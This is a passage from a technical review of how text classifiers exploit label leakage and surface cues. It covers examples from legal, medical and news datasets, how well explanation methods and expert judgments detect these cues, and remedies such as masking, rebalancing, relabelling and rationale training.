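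The best classifier was a linear model that used the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases, weighted by TF-IDF. Watson and colleagues read its weights directly instead of using a local explanation method such as LIME or SHAP. That choice makes little difference for a linear model, because its local explanations largely follow the weights. But the study does not show whether an explanation method applied to a transformer would have found the same phrases.

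The researchers used DeepSeek, a large language model, to find phrases that gave away the outcome. It sorted all 5,000 phrases into explicit leakage, implicit leakage and no leakage, without access to the weights or the outcomes. It marked 200 phrases, or 4%, as leakage. These were more likely than the others to have very large weights. For example, "claimant failed to" was a strong sign of a loss, and "unauthorised deduction from" of a win.

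The list is only a rough guide to leakage. On a sample of 30 phrases, the two legal reviewers, a doctoral candidate and a professor, agreed with each other on 73%, while DeepSeek agreed with the doctoral candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. Random guessing would match either reviewer on about half. "Unauthorised deduction from" is a questionable entry because it names a type of claim, one for wages that an employer has withheld, and a claimant would use those words before any hearing. Claims of this type may succeed more often, in which case the phrase is a legal term with real predictive value.

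The list may also be incomplete. If one in twenty of the 4,800 unmarked phrases revealed something about the outcome, there would be 240 further leaks, more than the list contains. The reviewers' sample included only ten unmarked phrases, too few to rule this out.

### Clean and leaky claims

Two legal experts also read the descriptions and summaries of the test claims and noted where the text revealed the outcome. At least one of them found such text in 289 claims (25.6%). All but one of the standard classifiers did substantially better on these claims than on the rest.

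The exception was a classifier that used single words, which scored 0.01 lower on the leaky claims. Watson and colleagues attribute this to the leaks being phrases rather than single words. "Was unfairly dismissed" reveals that the claimant won, but "unfairly" and "dismissed" also appear in claims that failed. A list of single words would have missed the problem for the same reason.

The difference between leaky and clean claims suggests that the classifier relies on phrases that reveal the outcome, but it could have other causes. Leaky claims may also be easier to predict from their facts, for example if the summary mentions that the claimant missed a deadline. Removing the phrases tests the classifier's reliance on them more directly.

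### The three experiments

Watson and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for wins, losses and other results, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A classifier that always predicted a loss would score about 22 out of 100 on this data.

| Classifier | Property tested | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on all 5,000 phrases | none (for comparison) | 62.27 |
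| Trained on the 200 marked phrases only | sufficient | 56.07 |
| Trained on all phrases, tested without the marked ones | needed | 60.85 |
| Trained and tested without the marked phrases | replaceable | 61.62 |

The marked phrases are close to sufficient. With only 4% of the features, the classifier kept about 85% of its improvement over always predicting a loss. It also did better than the two legal experts, who scored about 51 predicting outcomes from the same descriptions and summaries.

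Some of the 200 phrases probably helped the classifier with claims in which the experts had seen nothing that gave away the outcome, as the name of a claim type could. The classifier limited to these phrases scored 56. A program that got every leaky claim right and guessed between a win and a loss in the rest would score about 53, and the classifier is unlikely to have got every leaky claim right.

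The finished classifier relied little on the phrases. Removing them from the test claims lowered its score by 1.42 points, though Watson and colleagues take this drop as evidence of reliance. If accuracy fell by the same amount, the classifier got about 16 more of the 1,128 claims wrong, and chance may explain part of such a small change. The drop is also small given that the phrases alone are enough for a score of 56. The remaining 4,800 phrases evidently carry much of the same information.

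Retraining without the marked phrases lowered the score by only 0.65 points. Watson and colleagues conclude that the classifier can still learn genuine legal signals when the shortcuts are gone. They may be right, but some of the remaining signals may also be leaks, because three-word phrases overlap. A text with "claimant failed to" will often contain "the claimant failed" too, so removing one has little effect if the other is not on the list.

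The summaries come from decisions in which a tribunal selected and presented facts to justify its result, and removing a list of phrases cannot undo that selection. Watson and colleagues cite earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights in which classifiers did worse with documents written before the judgment. They add that such documents can lack relevant facts, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

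The choice of list also affects retraining tests in the other direction, because if the list includes valid evidence, the retrained classifier will do worse for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) masked words in the training texts of a classifier that identifies the design of medical studies. Performance on ordinary test texts was best when the researchers masked 30% of the training texts, and fell as they masked more. They suggest that heavy masking removed words that were informative about the label.

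### Separating the words from the damage

Deleting words also shortens a text and breaks its grammar, and either effect can lower performance. Bommarito (2026) controlled for the loss of length in *SHELF*, a library classification benchmark of 62,899 documents written by language models. He removed from each document the words that named its own subject, topics or genre, about nine words on average. In a second copy, he removed the same number of words at random.

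Removing the label words lowered macro-F1 for assigning documents to 21 subjects by about 3.4 points, while the random deletions made almost no difference. In passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of digitised books, removing the label words lowered the score by 1.2 points, and random deletions again had little effect. Shorter texts therefore do not explain the drops. The two drops are not directly comparable, however, because the Gutenberg passages lost fewer than two words on average.

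Choosing which words to delete based on each document's label can create a new cue. For example, if "birds" is deleted only from documents about birds, it may still appear in a document about farming. A classifier trained on the altered texts could then learn that a document containing "birds" is not about birds. Deleting the same list of words from every document, as in the tribunal study, avoids this problem.

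Another way to avoid damaged text is to find texts that never contained the words. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) used both approaches. Its system combines three transformers to sort posts, mostly from Reddit, into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. The labels reflect what people said about themselves or where they posted, not a clinical diagnosis.

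| Test posts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.844 |
| Reddit vocabulary masked | 0.845 |
| Reddit vocabulary and condition names masked | 0.753 |
| Posts that never name a condition, unaltered | 0.792 |

Masking words typical of Reddit had no effect, so the classifier did not depend on the words on that list, though it may still have used other features of the site's style. Masking the names of conditions, which occur in 45.4% of posts, lowered the score by about nine points. More than 60% of that drop came from schizophrenia, where F1 fell from 0.764 to 0.537, but the test set contained only 75 schizophrenia posts. F1 for suicidal ideation barely changed.

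The paper treats the result for unaltered posts as more informative because the system was not trained on masked posts. The system does about five points worse on unaltered posts that don't name a condition, compared with nine points worse on masked posts. But the five-point figure comes from comparing different posts, and people who never name their condition may write shorter or vaguer posts that would be harder to classify in any case. Neither figure shows how well the system would do if the researchers retrained it without the names.

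### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Replacing a word can keep the text grammatical, but the result depends on the replacement. *Double Trouble* (2021) criticises a method that scores a word by averaging the change in the classifier's prediction over replacements that BERT suggests. When the surrounding words make the original word easy to predict, BERT mostly puts the same word back, and the score is close to zero. For example, the score for "stepping" in "stepping stone" stayed near zero even when the researchers gave the classifier random weights, so it did not measure how much the classifier relied on the word.

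Fixed legal phrases are especially vulnerable to this error. For example, a classifier might add 0.60 to the probability of an amendment when the text contains "replaced by the following". If BERT fills in "following" 95% of the time, and every other replacement breaks the phrase, the measured effect is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, which makes a decisive word look irrelevant. *Double Trouble* finds that plain deletion gives more accurate and more plausible scores. It also notes that deleting any one word has only a marginal effect on accuracy, which is a reason to test groups of words together.

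In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava instead use a language model to rewrite the text, removing a suspected cue without changing the correct label. If the classifier's prediction changes, it was responding to the cue and not only to the meaning.

Replacing words while keeping the meaning is a narrower test than deleting them. Deleting "shall" from "operators shall notify" also removes the duty, so a good classifier should change its prediction. Rewriting the sentence as "operators are required to inform" keeps the duty, and a classifier that still labels it regulatory has learned more than the words "shall" and "notify". BERT passed this kind of test on film reviews for all 13 groups of sentiment words that the researchers removed.

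### How UNMASK finds and tests its cues

UNMASK starts without a list of suspected words. For MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, Ravuru and Srivastava showed GPT-4o batches of training examples without their labels and asked it to write the surface patterns it found as short Python rules that return true or false for any pair. One rule returns true if the two sentences share more than two words. A computer can run the rules, so nobody has to judge whether a cue is present.

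The model proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty rules left 172. The researchers then tested whether each rule was associated with a label in one part of the data and repeated the test in another part, correcting for the large number of tests. They dropped patterns that had weak associations, appeared in over 90% of a label's examples, or predicted the label poorly. From the rest, they kept the ten with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

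The steps so far mainly describe the data. To test a trained model, the researchers first took pairs in which a cue pointed to the wrong label and checked whether the model chose that label more often than when the cue was absent. It did for all ten cues. GPT-4o then rewrote pairs to remove the cues. A program ran the rule again to confirm that the cue was gone, and a second language model labeled the rewritten pairs without being given the expected label.

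For each accepted rewrite, the researchers calculated

Δp = p(label, rewritten text) − p(label, original text)

where "label" is the one associated with the cue. They counted a cue as used if the average fell by more than three percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. They repeated the test with three separately trained copies of each model.

One of the rewritten pairs is about temples in Nepal. The original first sentence states that Hindu and Buddhist temples may both have the form of a pagoda, and uses "all" twice. The second denies this "because no one knows this construction style". The rewrite removes both uses of "all" and rewords the denial using "cannot" and "unknown". The sentences still contradict each other, but the rules for four cues no longer apply.

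The negation rule looks for words such as "not", "never", "no" and "can't" but omits "cannot", so the program accepted a negated sentence in this example. A model that responds to negation in general could still respond to the negation in that sentence, and the test would then understate the model's reliance on it.

Removing four cues together creates an error in the opposite direction, because each cue gets credit for the whole change in the prediction even if only one caused it. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their figures are upper limits for the individual cues. A smaller concern is that rewriting may change a text's meaning. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites, half from MNLI and half from the toxicity data, and found that 94 still had the correct label.

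### Nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa

The researchers tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar transformer with more pretraining. BERT depended on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. The table lists six of the ten cues, with the average change in BERT's probability for the associated label.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
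| More than two words shared | follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | used | used |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | used | used |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | used | used |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | used | not shown |
| "There" or "is" first, "no" or "none" second | contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | used | not shown |
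| "Always" or "every" first, "never" or "no" second | contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | not shown | not shown |

The strength of a cue's correlation with a label in the data poorly predicted how much a model relied on it. Shared words had one of the lower odds ratios but the largest effect on BERT. Both models were trained on the same pairs, but three cues for contradiction had effects of 7 to 10 points on BERT and less than three on RoBERTa. An audit of the dataset alone would not have revealed this difference between the models.

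BERT may use the last cue in the table even though the test did not detect it. Removing the cue lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation, but the researchers had only 27 rewritten pairs to test, compared with 421 for negation. They calculated that a test with 27 pairs had a 34% chance of detecting such an effect. The evidence that RoBERTa ignores the pattern with "there" and "no" is better, since the result for 78 pairs was very close to zero.

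On the toxicity data, the models depended on all ten cues and the effects were much larger. Removing words for sexual orientation lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 49 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. The researchers also ran a stricter test that removed one cue and kept the others. BERT showed reliance on nine of the ten cues in this test. The exception was interjections, so their effect in the joint test may have come from other cues in the same comments.

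### When the signal is spread over thousands of words

The tests so far began with a list of words that the classifier was suspected of relying on. Such a list is useful only if the classifier's evidence is concentrated in few enough words to list. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a popular fake-news dataset in which the evidence is spread over too many words for that. The dataset contains 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers often exceed 98% accuracy on it.

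The dataset contains obvious clues to whether an article is real or fake. The agency's name in brackets appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The field for an article's subject uses different values for the two classes, so a classifier given only this field was right every time. In an ordinary random split, 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data.

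After Verma excluded the subject field, deleted the agency name "Reuters" and removed the duplicates, a linear classifier's F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. "Reuters" alone was enough to identify nearly every real article, but the classifier could do almost as well with the remaining words.

Verma then ranked the remaining single words by the size of their weights and removed the highest-ranked ones from the vocabulary, along with any two-word phrases that contained them.

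| Words removed | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 50 | 0.966 |
| 100 | 0.960 |
| 500 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

The removed words mattered somewhat, since the gap between the F1 score and a perfect score grew about fourfold. But F1 was still 0.926 after the removal of 1,000 words, so the shortcut is not confined to a short list of words. The first words removed included "said", "video", "washington", "image", "featured", "getty" and several days of the week. Reuters reports attribute statements and name the day, while the fake articles came from websites that embed videos and credit their pictures to Getty Images. Verma concludes that the classifier recognises a publishing style that shows in thousands of small word choices.

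A list of this classifier's top ten or twenty words would mislead readers by suggesting that the problem lies in a few words that someone could delete, and by exaggerating those words' share of the decision. The average article in the training data contained 190 of the classifier's features. If ten of them add 0.10 each to the log-odds and the other 180 together add 5, the article has a probability of 0.998. Deleting the ten lowers it only to 0.993, because the classifier is still using the same publishing style through the other 180 features. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the ten words were irrelevant, or that the classifier had sound evidence to fall back on.

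The tribunal classifier also lost little performance when the researchers removed its suspicious phrases and retrained it. Watson and colleagues attribute the remaining performance to genuine legal signals, while Verma attributes that in the news data to more of the same shortcut. A small loss after retraining is compatible with either explanation. To choose between them, researchers need texts in which the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label.

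Verma tried this in two ways, using the best linear classifier and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The first test trained them on some subjects, mainly US politics, and tested them on others, such as world news. Average precision, which measures how well the scores rank fake articles above real ones, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475 for the linear classifier and further, from 1.0000 to 0.8711, for DistilBERT. DistilBERT also labelled almost every article from the new subjects fake, although its F1 on held-out articles from the training subjects had been 0.9995. The second test split the articles by date and hardly lowered performance, presumably because publishers kept the same style over the period.

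The second test used 1,267 political statements from LIAR, a separate collection rated by fact-checkers. Verma measured the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen false statement higher than a randomly chosen true one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Three classifiers trained on the news articles scored between 0.54 and 0.57, and all were less accurate than a classifier that labels every statement true. The change of format may partly explain this failure, because the statements averaged 18 words and the articles about 415. Verma recommends repeating the test with full-length articles from other sources.

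## Judging whether the evidence is appropriate and correcting the classifier

Removing or replacing words shows whether a classifier relies on them, but whether it should depends on the field. Four questions help to decide this. Is the word part of the label's definition? Is it already in the text when someone needs the prediction? Does its meaning in the sentence support the label? Would its link with the label hold for other authors, periods and institutions?

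Two terms show how the answers can differ. One is "unlawful", in a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find that a state violated someone's rights. The other is "acyclovir", an antiviral drug, in a classifier that assigns standard diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) found that coding models sometimes picked out a drug as evidence along with the disease, such as "acyclovir" along with "shingles".

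### "Unlawful" and "acyclovir"

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life or correspondence only in accordance with the law. Unlawfulness is therefore part of the legal test, though a lawful interference can still violate Article 8 if it is disproportionate. "Acyclovir", however, is not part of the definition of shingles, which is an infection regardless of how it is treated.

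Whether a word is available to the classifier depends on when the prediction is made. A lawyer who wants a prediction before the judgment can already read what the national courts decided, so "unlawful" is available if it comes from their rulings. If it comes from the European Court's own conclusion, it is leakage. Hospital coders work from the finished summary, which lists the drugs, but a system that suggested diagnoses on arrival would not have the name of a drug that doctors prescribed later. Beckh and colleagues add that a drug given after the diagnosis does not explain the diagnosis, while one taken before the hospital stay indicates a disease but should not be the main evidence for it.

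Context can reverse what "unlawful" or "acyclovir" indicates. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) describes a case about printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners in Turkey. A language model concluded that the facts strongly supported a finding of unlawfulness, but the European Court accepted that the interference had a legal basis. The paper reports that the model repeatedly relied too heavily on the findings of national courts, some of which higher courts had overturned. The word "unlawful" may therefore come from an opinion that no longer stands. Similarly, a discharge summary can mention acyclovir because the patient is allergic to it.

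The Convention's requirement of lawfulness applies in every member state, so the link between "unlawful" and a violation should be fairly stable, although national courts may word the same finding differently. The link between acyclovir and shingles is weaker because doctors also prescribe the drug for other herpes infections, and a hospital may switch to a different antiviral.

The four questions are not equally important. A word that will be missing in real use is unsuitable, even if it fits the definition well. A word outside the definition can still be useful supporting evidence. For example, "acyclovir" can help a coder who then checks the diagnosis. "Unlawful" is appropriate evidence only if the classifier can distinguish a finding that stands from one that a higher court has overturned.

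### When explanations and experts disagree

Answering these questions for every word takes a long time, so researchers usually ask experts to mark the evidence in a set of texts once, then measure how much the explanations overlap with the marked evidence.

Beckh, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Feature Attribution in Long Text Classification of Standards*, found no overlap. They tested two explanation methods on about 1,000 documents from a project that assesses the technological suitability of standards. The documents are long and technical, each can have several labels, and people had marked the evidence. Both methods took at least five minutes per explanation on average.

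A result like this may arise because the classifier relies on the wrong words, because the explanation misrepresents a classifier that relies on the right ones, or because the experts marked only part of the valid evidence. The researchers looked for reasons in the task, the model and the explanation method.

Incomplete marking is common. In the medical coding study, two teams of professional coders marked evidence in hospital records. One team marked enough to justify each code, averaging 11.3 passages per document, and the other marked all the evidence it found, averaging 31.4. The teams agreed on 331 codes in the notes they had both worked on, but the first team's evidence was contained in the second team's for only 55 of those codes. An explanation that matched one team perfectly would therefore often fail to match the other.

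Repetition also lowers the measured overlap. If "hypertension" appears four times in a summary and the coder marks the first mention, an explanation that highlights only the third has an overlap of zero, although the word is the same. Beckh and colleagues tested two models on 586 pieces of coder evidence. For the better model, about 80% of explanations contained at least one marked token, but only 15% matched the evidence exactly. When the researchers read the explanations with no overlap, they judged that 46% had the same meaning as the marked evidence. This figure is approximate because they had only basic medical knowledge and ignored the context. Over a third of the explanations (212 of 586) were also for codes the model had failed to predict.

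*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) finds that human rationales tend to be redundant in single-text classification. A classifier can then reach the right answer from passages the expert did not need to mark.

### Experts' ratings of LIME and SHAP

Experts can also rate explanations directly. In *Evaluation of LIME and SHAP in Explaining Automatic ICD-10 Classifications*, Dolk, Davidsen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned SweDeClin-BERT to assign 18 diagnosis codes to discharge summaries from gastrointestinal care. This model was also one of those in the Swedish drug study. Seven doctors and a professional coder rated explanations of 15 summaries from 1 to 5. Each explanation showed the ten words with the highest LIME or SHAP scores, in the same visual style for both methods.

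| Average rating | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.47 | 2.99 |
| Satisfaction | 2.44 | 3.04 |
| Usefulness for coding | 2.39 | 2.99 |

SHAP did better on all three measures, but its scores only reached the middle of the scale. The researchers treated the 120 ratings for each method as independent in their statistical tests, although the ratings came from eight people and 15 summaries, so the difference is less certain than the test results indicate.

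The comparison may also be unfair to LIME. To save computation, Dolk and colleagues used 100 altered copies of each summary instead of the default 5,000. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation for hospital notes, this raises the sampling error of a word's score from about 0.006 to 0.04, enough to put many of the words on a ten-word list there by chance. Some of the rated explanations were also for wrong predictions. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should often look unconvincing, so a low rating for it does not count against the method.

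### Broken fragments from human rights cases

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested explanations for faithfulness and compared them with a lawyer's judgment. They trained LEGAL-BERT to predict violations from European Court of Human Rights cases, with an F1 of 0.77. They then used two methods to extract the passages that seemed to determine each prediction. A legal expert read only these passages from ten cases and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. The expert found that the passages did neither in nine cases for one method and in seven for the other, MaRC.

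Many of MaRC's passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates. A second expert marked evidence in the same cases and chose whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them. These human rationales contained less text in total than MaRC's passages (3,959 tokens against 5,183), so MaRC's problem was not that it selected too little text.

MaRC nevertheless did well on measures of faithfulness. On scales where higher is better, it scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random passages. But MaRC searches for passages that meet these two criteria, which gives it an advantage, so the scores alone don't establish that the classifier relies on fragments no lawyer would accept. When the classifier received only MaRC's passages, its F1 was 0.58, not much above the 0.51 for random ones. MaRC also did not rank first in another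 test, which removed the highest-ranked words and retrained the classifier. The study shows that the extracted passages are unusable as legal reasons, but not how much of the fault lies with the classifier.

The researchers also tested three language models as replacements for the legal expert. The best agreement was a kappa of 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Newer models may do better than these older open ones, but there were too few cases to establish reliability.

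### Finding the cause of a mismatch

Some precautions reduce the ambiguity. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) compared explanations with human judgments only where the classifier gave its answer a probability above 0.9, so that a weak classifier or an ambiguous text would not make the explanations look bad. It also left out a task on which people were only about 55% accurate, because their judgments of the evidence would have been unreliable.

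For the mismatches that remain, analysts can delete the expert's passage and the highlighted passage in turn, and compare each effect with that of deleting random text of the same length. If only the expert's passage matters, the explanation is probably wrong. If only the highlighted passage matters, the classifier probably uses something in it, and the expert should decide whether it is overlooked evidence or a shortcut. If neither matters, the text may repeat the same evidence, or the classifier may draw on many small cues. Deleting both passages together can help distinguish these two possibilities.

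### Can people spot a faulty classifier?

Experts can correct a classifier only if they can find the fault from its explanations. The original LIME experiments of 2016 had encouraging results. Crowd workers picked the better of two newsgroup classifiers and removed unsuitable words from the worse one. Three rounds of removing words took just under 11 minutes in all. On average, at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of the 200 words removed.

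In another of these experiments, 27 graduate students examined an image classifier that had learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Ten trusted it before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Both faults were easy to spot because a highlighted patch of snow or the word "Posting" is obviously not a valid reason for a prediction.

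Later studies were less favourable. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), people did not convincingly reject an image classifier that relied on backgrounds, although they did reject classifiers with other faults. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether knowing what to look for matters. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts.

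None of the three kinds of explanation helped the uninformed group detect the shortcut. Only one kind helped the informed group, and only when the shortcut was visible. This kind measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined in advance, such as a striped pattern. In separate tests without participants, attribution methods sometimes indicated that the model relied on a shortcut it did not use.

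These were image tasks, but texts have similar problems. A stray header word is like a visible tag, while a publisher's style, spread over thousands of words, is more like a blurred background. The text study *NoMatterXAI* (2024) fits the same pattern. It changed the gender words in 500 texts, summarised how three classifiers responded, and gave participants a definition of bias. The participants then ranked the classifiers by bias better than chance. They knew what kind of fault to look for, and the summary covered many texts instead of one.

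### Trust without better judgment

People's ratings of an explanation may not reflect how much it helps them. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024), participants guessed a classifier's predictions. Explanations raised their accuracy by at least 12.9%, and integrated gradients helped slightly more than LIME. But participants were least confident with integrated gradients, and they rated LIME higher on every criterion except satisfaction.

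Explanations can also increase trust in wrong answers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which those who saw explanations were more likely to accept a model's decisions, even incorrect ones. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a smaller experiment, in which 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust a faulty model when a misleading explanation accompanied its decisions, although the decisions were the same. The same review cites a study in which an explanation that revealed a model's bias significantly reduced trust in the model.

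In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to classify news articles as left, centre or right, before and after they saw a label and an explanation from GPT-4. Participants became more confident whether or not GPT-4's label matched the rating of the article's publisher. The odds of changing their answer were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones. This difference is better evidence than the rise in confidence that explanations persuade people, because some of that rise may have come from the label itself, and a publisher's rating can be wrong for a single article.

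These findings support the criticism that explanations invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief. A doctor who expects medical reasoning may see "cystoscopy" on a list and ignore the underscores around it. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on a hospital's name may find the name highlighted even though the classifier does not need it. Analysts can guard against this bias by listing the words they would accept as evidence before they see any scores. They can also mix in explanations from a copy of the classifier deliberately trained to rely on a shortcut. If experts cannot tell the two classifiers apart, their approval of the real one is little evidence that it relies on appropriate words.

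### Masking the suspicious words

The remedy that takes the least effort is to mask an unsuitable word in all texts and retrain. Accuracy may drop only slightly, as it did when the tribunal researchers retrained their classifier without 200 leaking phrases. Masking works best for words that are never valid evidence, such as message headers.

Masking does more harm when the word is a specialist term. Masking "acyclovir" would make a coding model rely on the stated diagnosis, but would also remove the only clue from a summary that never names the disease. Masking "unlawful" would remove part of the legal test. For such words, it is better to mask only the occurrences that fail one of the four questions, such as quotations from an overturned ruling. This requires a reliable way to identify those passages in new texts as well as in the training data.

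### Training on experts' reasons

Developers can instead show the classifier which words experts consider relevant. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, train a classifier to minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = w₁ × classification loss + w₂ × rationale loss

The weights add up to 1. The rationale loss compares the classifier's score for the words an expert marked with its scores for random words from the same text:

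rationale loss = −ln( e^(score of marked words) / Σ e^(score of each set of words) )

The sum covers the marked words and the random sets. If the marked words score 2 for the correct class and two random sets score 1 and 0, the loss is about 0.41. If all three score 1, the loss is 1.10, so training favours a higher score for the marked words.

The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on three datasets, with a range of different weights. They used LIME to measure each classifier's plausibility, which is how well its word scores ranked marked words above others, on a scale from 0 to 100. In eight of the nine combinations, the version they selected gained 0.4 to 2.5 points of plausibility, and accuracy changed by less than one point. The exception was a hate speech classifier based on word counts, which gained 7.0 points of plausibility but lost 9.4 points of accuracy. The researchers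 chose these versions by hand from the test results, so the trade-offs would probably be somewhat worse on new texts.

Experts' time is also expensive. Namazov and colleagues spent thousands of euros on legal experts for a study of ten cases, and training needs far more than ten marked texts.

### Changing the explanation instead of the reliance

A classifier trained on rationales can produce better explanations while relying on much the same evidence as before. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) showed this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* with a transformer trained on short film reviews. They added a loss that penalised explanations for differing from human rationales. One version applied this loss to attention in the top layer. Another combined attention across all layers and forced the loss to a low value.

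The researchers then measured plausibility with several methods, including DecompX, which was not used in training. In the table, a random ranking has a plausibility of 50, and perfect agreement with the rationales scores 100. The last column gives F1 on a separate collection of longer film reviews.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention across layers | DecompX | F1, longer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
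| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 91.0 |
| Loss on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 93.1 |
| Low loss forced across layers | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 89.6 |

Training on top-layer attention more than doubled the plausibility of the attention explanation but barely changed the DecompX result. By the top layer, the network has mixed information between words, so attention to "dreadful" can carry information that came from an actor's name. The network can therefore lower the loss by moving information between positions without changing the evidence it uses.

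Forcing a low loss across all layers made the explanations more plausible under every method, which suggests that the classifier did come to rely more on the marked words. But F1 fell by about 1.5 to 2.5 points on all four outside collections of reviews. The version trained on top-layer attention did slightly better than the ordinarily trained version on all four, so its gains apparently did not come from greater reliance on the marked words. Results on the longer reviews varied by several points between training runs, so the small differences there are uncertain.

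Jacovi and Goldberg object that pursuing plausibility may produce convincing but unfaithful explanations. Resck and colleagues reply that their loss never involves the explanation method, so the classifier cannot learn to manipulate it. This is an advantage over training on attention. It may also help explain why their gains were mostly small, since LIME's scores become more plausible only if the classifier changes how it responds to the words.

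The same caution applies to medical coding. Beckh and colleagues compared a model trained on coders' evidence with one trained without it. The model trained on the evidence matched it exactly 89 times, compared with 65 for the other model, but predicted slightly fewer of the 586 codes correctly (374 compared with 379). The training adjusted the model's attention weights, which the explanation method uses, so some of the closer match may come from the explanation alone. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve* (2024) reports that models trained to withstand small changes to their input can give explanations as plausible as those of models trained on marked evidence. Developers who only want plausible explanations may therefore not need to pay for marked evidence.

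A better test of reliance is to plant a shortcut in the training data and measure performance on data without it. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) used this test on a newer method of learning from given reasons. On all three datasets, the method did better than both ordinary training and a method that penalises gradients. Because the test measures predictions, a change in the explanation alone could not have produced this improvement.

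### Rebalancing the data

Rebalancing removes or adds texts until a cue no longer predicts the label. Suppose a phrase from a reporting form appears in 1,000 non-serious and 250 serious drug reports, and 800 reports of each kind lack it. Dropping 750 of the non-serious reports with the phrase leaves 250 of each kind with it. The phrase alone then no longer predicts the label, but the dataset is 26% smaller.

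The rebalanced data also differs from real use, where only 20% of reports with the phrase would be serious, compared with half in training. The classifier would therefore tend to overestimate how likely these reports are to be serious until someone adjusted its probabilities. An agency that mainly fears missing serious cases might accept this.

Finding texts that contradict a cue can be harder than dropping other texts, though Ravuru and Srivastava's screening for reliance does collect texts in which a cue points to the wrong label. Balancing only the classes does not solve the problem, because a cue can still be more common in one class. It can also require discarding many texts. Namazov and colleagues had 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without, and discarded about 90% of the first group to make the numbers equal. They kept the mix of Convention articles and years similar, which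 prevented the selection from adding a new cue.

### Correcting the labels

When a text's label is wrong, a classifier can rely on appropriate words and still be counted as wrong. Namazov and colleagues checked the labels in two earlier collections of human rights cases. In the first, from 2019, 5,263 cases were labelled "non-violation", but only 1,143 were real non-violations. The Court had declared 3,770 of the others inadmissible, so it had never decided whether a violation occurred. In the second, from 2021, 1,005 of the 1,045 "non-violation" labels were correct.

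A classifier trained on the first collection could do well by recognising inadmissible cases. Its explanations might then highlight missed deadlines or procedural terms as evidence that the state had respected someone's rights. Neither masking nor training on rationales would fix this, because the classifier would have learned the labels correctly.

Correction takes experts' time and can leave little data, as when the number of cases fell from 5,263 to 1,143. The Swedish drug study relabelled only misclassified reports, but experts should also check a random sample of texts.

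### Adding explicit rules

Rules suit labels that people express in only a few ways. In the medical coding data, coders marked evidence for high blood pressure 133 times but used only eight expressions, such as "hypertension" and "HTN". For a history of smoking, they marked 20 passages with 19 different wordings. Beckh and colleagues suggest that rules could handle part of the task and a trained model the rest. But for most codes, the marked evidence shared almost no words with the official description, so rules based on those descriptions would miss it. A rule for "hypertension" would also need to recognise negations such as "no history of hypertension".

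In the study of EU legislation, the classifier and the grammar rules disagreed on about 20% of the test sentences and were both wrong on about 8%. A system that accepted a label only when the two agreed would decide about 80% of the sentences automatically and get about 90% of those right, compared with 84% for the classifier alone. People would have to read the rest, about 120,000 of the 600,000 sentences in the full collection, and would not see the sentences on which the classifier and the rules made the same mistake.
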